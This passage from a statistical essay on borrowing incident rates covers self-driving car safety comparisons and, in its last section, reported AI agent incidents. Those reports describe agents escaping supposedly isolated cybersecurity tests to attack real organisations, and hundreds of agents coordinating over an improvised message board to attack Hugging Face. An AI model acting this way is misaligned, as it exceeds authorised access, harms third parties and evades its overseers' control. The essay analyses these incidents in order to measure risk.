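Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2014), and earlier work, answered this question with causal diagrams. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then marks every variable whose behaviour might differ between the two populations. The result is *transportable* if the analyst can calculate it for the target population from the available data. In the simplest case, there is a set of measured variables, Z, that accounts for every route by which the marked differences could affect the outcome. Then:

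P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P is a probability in the reference population and P* is one in the target. The expression do(x) means somebody sets x rather than observing it. The formula takes the chance of the outcome for each value of z from the reference population, and the frequency of each value from the target. This is standardisation again, but the diagram now determines which conditions to use.

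Suppose the coding agent's two groups of customers differ in the jobs they assign and in the quality of their backups, and that both affect whether data are lost. The company then needs to adjust for both. If nobody recorded the quality of the backups, the company can't borrow the old rate, however many runs it has.

The diagram also shows that the company should adjust for what customers bring to the agent, but not for what the agent does with it. Suppose the new agent is careless and issues twice as many delete commands per job as the old one. If the company standardises by the number of delete commands, it doubles the expected number of incidents, and the incidents caused by the carelessness no longer look surprising.

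The weakness of this method is that the diagram comes from judgement. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it behaves the same way in both populations, and a handful of incidents is too few to test that assumption.

### When use differs from testing

Standardisation needs a rate for each condition, but a record without failures gives only upper bounds. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, therefore calculate the worst case. They consider software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testers divide emergencies into classes and run n_i tests of class i, all without a failure. If the software fails with probability q_i in that class, the chance of a clean record is about e^(−Σ q_i n_i). At 95% confidence, the failure probabilities must therefore satisfy:

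Σ q_i n_i ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3

This is the rule of three, shared out among the classes. If class i makes up a share p_i of emergencies in real use, the overall failure probability is Σ p_i q_i. It is highest when the entire allowance of 3 goes to the class with the fewest tests relative to its use:

upper bound = 3 × max(p_i / n_i)

If testing matches use, p_i/n_i is the same for every class, and the bound is the usual 3/N for N tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, software passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which gives a bound of 0.1%. One class had only six tests, because engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of emergencies. If it turns out to make up 10.2%, the exact bound rises to 4%. Six clean tests can't rule out a failure probability of 39% in that class, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%. (The approximate formula gives 5%.)

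With 300 more clean tests of the rare class, the bound falls to 0.22%, and with 300 more of every class it returns to 0.1%. Testing rare conditions more often than they occur therefore takes little extra work and protects the bound against wrong assumptions about how people will use a system.

If a class has no tests, the software could fail every time, so the class adds its whole share of runs to the upper bound on the failure rate. If the coding agent reads web pages in 2% of its runs and nobody tested it on any, the bound is at least 2%, or 1,000 destroyed databases in 50,000 runs. That figure is implausibly high, but justifying a lower one requires evidence from outside the test record, such as attacks on similar agents.

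The method assumes that the analyst can list every class in advance, and that the tests within each class resemble real use. Engineers can attempt such a list for a reactor, but it is harder to make one for a coding agent, because customers can ask for almost anything and the company could divide their requests by task, programming language, database size or in many other ways.

### The reference class problem

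Each way of dividing the cases can give a different rate. Philosophers have discussed this *reference class problem* since the nineteenth century. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that versions of it arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not just those that define probabilities as frequencies. Even if the probability of an incident within each class is clear, it is hard to justify treating one of these as *the* probability for the case at hand.

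In March 2026 the Air Force announced results on cancer in its missile community, based on all federal cancer registries and 43 regional ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that melanoma was significantly more common in the missile community than in the general population, but not more common than among other Air Force personnel. Whether the missile community has too many melanomas therefore depends on the comparison group. The general population is the right group for asking whether people in the missile community have an unusual risk, while other Air Force personnel are better for asking whether missile work causes it.

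The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrower classes have shorter records, and a case may belong to several overlapping classes. Suppose a bank uses the new coding agent to move data, and the agent causes two incidents in 50,000 runs. The old agent caused one incident per 25,000 runs when it moved data and one per 250,000 when it worked for banks, but it moved data for banks too rarely to give a reliable rate. At the first rate, the expected number of incidents is two, and the chance of at least two is 59%. At the second, the expected number is 0.2, and the chance is 1.8%.

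More data on either class would make its rate more precise but wouldn't show which rate to use. Knowing why banks had so few incidents would help more. If only 4% of their jobs moved data, that alone would explain their low rate, and the company should expect two incidents. If banks were safer because they keep excellent backups, those backups would also protect them when they move data, and two incidents would be much more worrying.

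## Self-driving cars measured against human drivers

Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla Model S hit a lorry trailer crossing a Florida highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In a statement called *A Tragic Loss*, Tesla wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, compared with one death for every 94 million miles driven in the US. Taken at face value, these figures give Autopilot a death rate 28% lower than that of ordinary driving.

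At the American rate, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles is 130/94, or 1.38, and the chance of at most one death is 60%. The Garwood interval for a single death runs from 1/55 of the American rate to four times that rate. If Autopilot had been twice as deadly as ordinary driving, the chance of at most one death would still have been 24%. The count was also uncertain, because Chinese state television reported later that year that a driver who died in January 2016 had been using Autopilot too. Two deaths would be more than the expected 1.38, but the chance of two or more at the American rate is 40%.

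The two populations also had little in common. People mostly used Autopilot on motorways, which have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The Model S was a new, heavy and expensive car, while the American figure also covers old cars and motorcycles. The American figure includes pedestrians and cyclists who were killed, whereas the one person killed in Tesla's figure was the driver.

All these differences push the transfer factor below 1. If they reduced it to a third, the expected count would be 0.46 and the chance of at least one death would be 37%. One death would look suspicious only if the factor were below 0.04. Brown's death therefore couldn't show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

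Crashes are much more common than deaths, and Tesla later began publishing crash rates every quarter. Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council reanalysed them in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. Tesla's figures implied that cars on Autopilot crashed about 43% less often per mile than Teslas without it. Adjusting for road type shrank that advantage to about 10%, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well left Autopilot with about 11% more crashes per mile. Together, the two adjustments roughly halved the number of crashes an analyst should have expected.

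### Fourteen crashes in Austin

In June 2025 Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. By mid-January 2026 the cars had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). Tesla's benchmark for people driving its cars is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. At that rate, the expected number of crashes is 3.5, and the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 55,000.

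This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the robotaxis drive worse than people. An expected count of 8.5 would raise the p-value to 5%, so a transfer factor of about 2.4 would make the record consistent with the benchmark.

Different definitions of a crash could easily produce a factor that large. Robotaxi companies have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order, and the reports have included many trivial bumps. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes with nobody in the driver's seat, but only 64 were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police.

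That is a factor of 5.8. If it also held for Tesla, the 14 crashes would include two or three that a person might have reported. Gioino's second benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles based on NHTSA figures, predicts 1.6 crashes. But the factor was probably smaller for Tesla, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold the month the service opened. Tesla's benchmark may also include some collisions too minor for a police report.

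The speeds of the cars suggest that the comparison depends on what counts as a crash. AGI Friday's newsletter analysis *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* lists the first nine crashes. In four of them, the robotaxi was stationary or moving at 2 mph or less. The same is true of three of the five later crashes that Gioino describes. Leaving out all seven would raise the p-value to 6.5%, but that would exclude too many if the benchmark includes similar bumps, or if another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi hard. In one of the other seven, the robotaxi drove into a fixed object at 17 mph, which is harder to excuse.

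The mileage estimate of 800,000 is also doubtful. It covers only paid trips, while the crash reports also cover test drives and empty cars on their way to customers. Counting those miles would make Tesla's record look better, though the total would have to reach 1.9 million to remove the discrepancy. But Tesla put safety drivers back behind the wheel for some trips from September, and AGI Friday points out that the dataset leaves out crashes on those trips. An analyst should therefore subtract the miles from those trips, which would make the record look worse.

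Two other differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. City streets have more crashes per mile than the mix of roads most people drive on, so an average for all Tesla drivers probably predicts too few crashes for Austin. But many of the robotaxis carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat. If the monitors prevented any crashes, the software alone would have had more than 14.

Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its crash descriptions, which outsiders need to sort its crashes as Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's. It redacts them all as confidential business information, and Gioino reports that no other company in the market does so. Tesla also changed its report of one July crash from property damage only to an injury requiring hospitalization.

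### How Waymo builds its benchmarks

Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so other people can repeat its calculations. On its safety website, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers after making several corrections, each meant to bring the transfer factor closer to 1.

To account for location, Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate of injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A single national rate would hide this difference, and Waymo advises against using one.

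Waymo leaves motorways out of both its own record and the human drivers' record, because its cars haven't driven enough on them. It also leaves out human-driven vehicles other than passenger cars, such as lorries. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't match the time of day because official mileage is reported as an annual average.

*Underreporting* matters because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore divides the human rate of injury crashes by 0.68. It doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, those comparisons slightly favor human drivers.

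Waymo matches severity by comparing crashes with the same outcome, such as an airbag deployment. It counts the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

The two rates must also use the same unit. If two cars crash into each other after driving 100 miles each, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record, like an individual driver's, counts every crash that one of its cars has with somebody else's, so the right benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile. American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the first figure would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

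Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | How many times too high the benchmark must be to remove significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 5 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 4.5 |
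| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 7.5 |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and the known problems with the benchmarks look too small to explain them. Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If human drivers in every city had Phoenix's low crash rate, Waymo would have 65% fewer.

Waymo's cars are new, as the Model S was in 2016, but their age explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

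The human benchmark also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It would be too easy a standard for judging whether Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person, but official mileage figures don't show how far sober, attentive people drive.

### An independent count

The IIHS study checked Waymo's record with a different method. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures as the police had recorded them and removed minor crashes from Waymo's side. To decide which ones to remove, they read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. They counted "maybe" as yes, which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

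In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, compared with 203 at the overall human rate. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Recalculating the expected count from each city's own rate gives 192 and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities made little difference. The results within cities varied more:

| City | Million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | Chance of a count at least as far from the expected one |
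|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | −76% | Almost 0 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | −35% | 1.4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | −71% | 0.01% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | 57% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to draw a useful conclusion about Waymo's cars there. The 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison showed 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

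San Francisco is more interesting, because 25 crashes are enough to show that 35% is a much smaller reduction than Phoenix's 76%. Part of the reason may lie in the borrowed rate. The two benchmarks for human injury crashes are directly comparable once the correction for underreporting is taken out of Waymo's. Per million miles, they are:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
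| Phoenix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Austin | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Waymo's benchmark and the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city, where streets are denser. If the same ratio held for all police-reported crashes, the expected number of crashes in San Francisco would be about 138 instead of the study's 38, and Waymo's 25 would be 82% fewer. The periods differ, so this is only a rough check.

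The official mileage is another possible cause. The total for human drivers in San Francisco rose by 29% in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in some of these figures. Measured against the human crash rate for 2023, Waymo would have had 43% fewer crashes than expected.

The study's biggest weakness is the subjective judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo had 88% fewer crashes than human drivers if only the 25 definite cases count, but 83% more if all 372 reported crashes do, and neither extreme is fair. Police involvement provides an independent check. The reports mention it for 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged too minor, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones. Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, still 59% below the human figure.

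Whether a vehicle needed towing, another common measure of severity, is a poor measure for robotaxis because companies often tow a car that has little damage but can't resume driving by itself. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If every tow counts as a serious crash, reversing accidents appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing accidents remained.

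Robotaxis also drive many miles empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often self-driving and human crashes cause injuries. Having nobody inside affects the severity of a crash, but it can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes overall, or why it has 82% fewer with airbag deployments, since its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

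### Taxi drivers in New York

A dispute in July 2026 shows how a bad borrowed rate can make a very small count misleading. A research programme at Hunter College in New York, run by former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, compared Waymo with the drivers it would replace in the city. The programme and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's cars were involved in crashes causing serious injury or death at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* said that robotaxis might cause more serious crashes than professional drivers.

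The claim rested on three Waymo crashes. Miller (2026) reports in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of them, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a human driver hit the line of cars at 98 mph and pushed one into the Waymo. Even with the reported rate, the test was weak, because three crashes at 1.5 times the expected rate implies an expected count of two, which gives a 32% chance of three or more.

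The borrowed rate was also implausible, since it made for-hire drivers about 14 times safer than the city's average driver, as Long Branch Mike noted in *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn’t hold up*. After Waymo pointed out flaws, the researchers retracted the report, citing discrepancies between city agencies in their data and their definitions of serious crashes. Nessen (2026) reported in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that the revised version found Waymo had 87% *fewer* crashes causing serious injury or death. If the revision used the same three crashes, the expected count had risen from 2 to about 23.

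Comparing robotaxis with taxi drivers is reasonable because robotaxis would replace them. But nobody publishes crash and mileage data for taxi drivers across American cities. Even a correct rate for New York would need adjusting before anyone applied it to Waymo's miles in Phoenix.

### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to expect a statistically significant result. By February 2026, its driverless cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, according to AGI Friday. One was the crash at the red light. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and a third vehicle then killed the motorcyclist. Waymo counts only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths through the end of June, so the number of fatal crashes can't have been above three by then, unless Waymo was still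 waiting for the police report on another.

In the four cities of the IIHS study, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to be involved in 6.0 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, with a 6% chance of two or fewer and a 15% chance of three or fewer. With two crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate. The result leans in Waymo's favour, but a one-sided test at the 5% level doesn't reject the human rate.

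Excluding the two crashes in which Waymo's cars weren't at fault would reduce its count to zero and the p-value to 0.25%. But the human rate also includes drivers who weren't at fault, and a fair test would have to exclude them too. If they made up half of the human total, the expected count would be 3 and the p-value 5%.

The borrowed rate may also be too high for the streets where Waymo drives. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Fewer people die in crashes on slow roads. If the correct rate were half the borrowed rate, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be 42%.

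If Waymo had no third fatal crash, the p-value would have fallen below 5% at about 286 million miles, which Waymo probably reached in July 2026. If the borrowed rate were half as high, Waymo would need twice as many miles. The 286 million figure is similar to RAND's estimate of 275 million miles without a death, though RAND counted people killed and the IIHS counted vehicles involved.

### From injuries to deaths

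Since fatal crashes are so rare, some people estimate their number from injury crashes instead. This requires borrowing a second rate. The analyst takes the share of human injury crashes that are fatal, s, and applies it to the new system's own injury crashes:

λ(fatal) = s × k(injury)

The idea of using common accidents to learn about the worst ones is older than self-driving cars. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that factories had 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. A safety manager can use the common accidents this way if the ratio is stable.

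In the IIHS data, after correcting for unreported injuries, about 1% of human drivers' injury crashes were fatal. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include 1.8 fatal ones, which fits the two that happened. Human drivers also have roughly ten crashes with serious injuries or deaths for each fatal crash. At that rate, Waymo's three such crashes would include only 0.3 fatal ones, and if both fatal crashes were among the three, the chance of at least two was 4%. Estimating directly from mileage gives 6.0 fatal crashes. The three predictions all rely on human rates, yet they differ by up to a factor of 20.

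An analyst can test the method on more data by using injury crashes to predict serious ones. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should include about ten with serious injuries or deaths. There were three, which would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time if the human ratio applied. Human severity ratios seem to exaggerate how severe Waymo's crashes are. Part of the difference may come from reporting, since Waymo has to count even an alleged minor injury, and part from Waymo cars driving with no one inside.

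Waymo's crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the human ones, and they are seldom fatal. Waymo also argues that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, the main causes of deaths in crashes involving human drivers. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths than the injury record suggests.

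Caution is warranted because software could have rare failures with no human equivalent, such as the one behind Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A severity ratio taken from human drivers gives no information about how often software will make mistakes like these, and a long record of minor rear-end crashes gives little.

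Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, thinks it will be years before anyone knows their net effect on safety at scale. He considers Waymo's claims overstated. Zipper (2026) is also sceptical in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

Waymo can reply with evidence that doesn't depend on the severity ratio. It simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, replaying human crashes can't test for failures peculiar to software, and Waymo ran the simulations itself. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious real crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and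 concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

Waymo is likely safer than human drivers when it comes to deaths, but the size of the improvement is still very uncertain. The doubts about deaths don't weaken the injury results, which would be a large benefit on their own.

Koopman adds that Waymo's results, even if correct, wouldn't apply to other companies. The IIHS study makes the same point, and it couldn't estimate crash rates for any of those companies. Cruise's cars had 41 driverless crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, compared with Waymo's 64, but only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

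## AI agent incidents that share a cause

Incidents with AI agents are often more closely connected than car crashes, because one mistake in setting up a test can affect every agent that runs in it. Two crashes on different streets usually have little to do with each other, even if the same software was driving both cars.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each time, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude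 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment allowed it.

Six runs were involved, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. The observed count could therefore be six, three or one, and each gives a different exact interval:

| What counts as one event | Count | Rate per million runs | 95% interval per million runs |
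|---|---|---|---|
| A run that attacked a real system | 6 | 43 | 16 to 93 |
| An incident | 3 | 21 | 4 to 62 |
| A shared cause | 1 | 7 | 0.2 to 40 |

The rows measure different things, so none of them is the single correct rate. The number of runs matters to someone deciding how many transcripts to review, and the number of incidents matters to someone worried about how many organisations an AI company might harm. But the first two ranges are too narrow because they assume independent events, and these events all depended on one partner's mistake. The last row avoids that problem but divides by the wrong exposure. Running a broken environment a thousand more times produces more attacks but not another misconfiguration, so an analyst who wants the rate of misconfigurations should divide by the number of environments or partners.

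### Which runs could have gone wrong

Even for attacks, 141,006 runs may be the wrong exposure. Anthropic chose runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but its July report doesn't say how many actually allowed access. A run in a sealed environment gives no information about what Claude does when it can reach real systems.

Later simulations suggest that few runs may have had broken environments. Anthropic built exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of them. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Six attacks would take only about 8 such runs at the higher rate, or 20 at the lower. The simulations may not predict real behaviour well, and the six real runs involved three different models. Still, the figure of 43 per million could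 mostly reflect how rare broken environments were, rather than how Claude behaves in one.

When Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, it found four incidents in total, or one per 120 million transcripts. The narrower search found three in 141,006, or one per 47,000. Both rates are arithmetically correct, but a company could cite the lower one to reassure people and a critic could cite the higher one to alarm them.

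The test rate of three in 141,006 is not a sensible basis for forecasting break-ins in ordinary agent sessions. Applying it to 10 million sessions a year would give 213 break-ins, but most users ask an agent to fix their code or book a flight, while the test told Claude to attack something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and working around obstacles. The runs in the incidents also lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, much longer than most ordinary sessions.

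Anthropic had also switched off safeguards used in its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that one set of these safeguards would have blocked all three original incidents, and another set would have blocked two. Blocking three out of three is encouraging, but by the exact version of the rule of three, it is consistent with missing up to 63% of such attacks.

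Correcting the partner's misconfiguration stops it from causing more incidents, but doesn't reduce the future rate to zero. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Ordinary agents are often given internet access deliberately too. The transfer factor for ordinary sessions is probably far below 1, but these incidents are too little evidence to tell whether it is a hundredth or a millionth.

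### A false count of zero

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July. It had been reviewing only a sample of most test transcripts, and it began the larger search because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Before Anthropic's search, an analyst would have recorded zero incidents in 141,006 runs. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 21 attacks per million runs, about half the rate of 43 per million that Anthropic found. The bound would have been too low because the count was wrong, not because of a fault in the formula.

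The July search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. This brought the total to four incidents across seven affected runs, all with the same shared cause.

The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe. This is a weak test, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. It is weaker still if the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

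### Failures that arrive together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and often the same prompt, tools and servers. A prompt that leads one copy into a mistake will probably lead others into the same mistake on similar tasks. Similarly, a software update might make a thousand self-driving cars start misreading the same road sign at once, which wouldn't happen with a thousand human drivers.

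A single cause can also produce incidents at more than one company. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner, and according to Cyber Daily, it attributed Meta's incident to the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Because the same fault caused both companies' incidents, someone who counted incidents by company could mistake Meta's for independent confirmation of Anthropic's.

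The *compound Poisson* model describes incidents like these. Causes arrive independently, so their number, N, follows a Poisson distribution with average μ. Each cause then produces a cluster of M incidents, where M can vary from one cause to the next. The total count is:

k = M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N

Its average is μ × E[M], and its variance is μ × E[M²], where E means the average over clusters. Dividing the second by the first gives the *variance-to-mean ratio*:

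φ = E[M²] / E[M]

If every cause produces one incident, φ = 1 and the model is the ordinary Poisson distribution; if every cause produces five, φ = 5. Counts with a φ above 1 are *overdispersed*. Differences between deployments' true rates, as in the gamma–Poisson model, also raise φ, so a list of totals may not show whether the overdispersion comes from shared causes or differing rates.

Suppose the coding agent still destroys one customer's data per 100,000 runs on average, but each flaw now destroys five customers' data at once. Over 50,000 runs, the expected number of incidents is still 0.5, but the expected number of flaws is only 0.1. The chance of no incidents rises from 61% to 90%, and the chance of five or more rises from about 1 in 5,800 to nearly 10%. An analyst who used the ordinary Poisson test would treat five incidents as very strong evidence that the agent had become more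 dangerous, even if its average rate had not changed.

Shared causes also make a clean record less informative. The chance of no incidents is the chance of no causes, e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number of causes. The company can therefore rule out the old rate only after enough clean runs that it would have expected three causes at that rate. That takes 1.5 million runs, up from 300,000 when incidents are independent.

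In Anthropic's July review, the three clusters contained four runs, one run and one run. The average size is 2 and the average squared size is 6, so φ is about 3. The six runs therefore provide roughly as much information about the rate as two (6/3) independent attacks would. Even two is a generous estimate, because the calculation assumes that the three incidents are independent of each other.

Dependence also weakens the common safety measure of having one agent check another's work. If the coding agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 runs and a reviewing agent misses 1% of mistakes, multiplying the two rates gives one disaster in 10 million runs. But a reviewer built on the same model may approve the same bad command. If it misses half of the disastrous mistakes, the rate is one in 200,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments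 in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

### Correcting for clusters

With a longer record, an analyst can estimate φ from the data. The usual method fits a model to the counts in successive periods, then compares each count, y, with the model's prediction, m:

φ = [Σ (y − m)² / m] / (n − p)

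Here n is the number of periods and p is the number of quantities the analyst estimated from the data. The *quasi-Poisson* correction keeps the estimated rate but multiplies its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, by √φ.

Suppose the coding company has equal exposure each month and records six incidents in a year, five of them in the same month. The model predicts 0.5 incidents a month, and φ is 4.2, so the standard error roughly doubles. But if the company records only one incident in the year, φ is exactly 1, whichever month the incident falls in and however many incidents the next flaw might cause. The analyst therefore can't detect clustering from a single incident, and has to judge it from what is known about the cause or borrow φ from another system along with the rate.

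Pan and colleagues applied the correction to *disengagements*, occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode. Their data cover four companies in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, and its rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over the two years. Under the Poisson assumption, this decline was 1.9 standard errors from zero, for a two-sided p-value of about 6%. But the variance of the counts was about twice the Poisson value (φ = 2.03), so the correction raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 and the p-value to about 19%.

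After the correction for overdispersion, Waymo's borderline sign of improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Waymo may still have been improving, and Pan and colleagues suggest continuing to monitor it instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's counts were even more overdispersed, with a φ of 2.99, but its rate fell by about 14% a month, and that decline remained clear after the correction.

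The correction also doesn't explain why the counts vary. Pan and colleagues mention bad months, changes in the fleet and different routes as possible reasons. The reason matters because a company that knew its disengagements came from one difficult route could standardise by route and might not need the correction.

### One event or 700

In the clusters described so far, the incidents shared a cause but did not affect each other. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test also influenced each other directly, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

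OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved. The number of agents known to be involved grew several hundredfold, but the number of attacks did not change.

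An analyst could estimate the rate to within about 8% if the 700 agents had acted independently, but if the attack was one event, the top of the exact confidence interval is 220 times the bottom. Counting the attack as one event is much closer to the truth for estimating how often something like this will happen. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, so that 2.3% joined the attack. Applying that rate to another company's 30,000 agents would predict about 700 attackers, but either none or a very large number is more likely.

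The agents' actions had several causes in common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one internal research model was mainly responsible, and that the agents shared infrastructure where they could leave each other messages. They were also stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task the models had solved before. Someone borrowing a rate from this test would need to know how many of the target deployment's tasks are impossible.

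Even the count of one event is debatable. Agents had set up an earlier message board during training in May, and OpenAI unknowingly wiped it when it rebuilt the affected service in early July. Agents had a new one running by 8 July. An analyst could reasonably count two cases of unauthorised communication, but they weren't independent, because much the same infrastructure was behind both.

The number 700 still helps to show how much damage a single failure could do. About 58% of the agents known to have used the board later joined the attack. This high proportion raises the question of whether contact with other agents changed their behaviour or whether the agents most inclined to cheat were the ones that found the board.

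### Cheating that spreads

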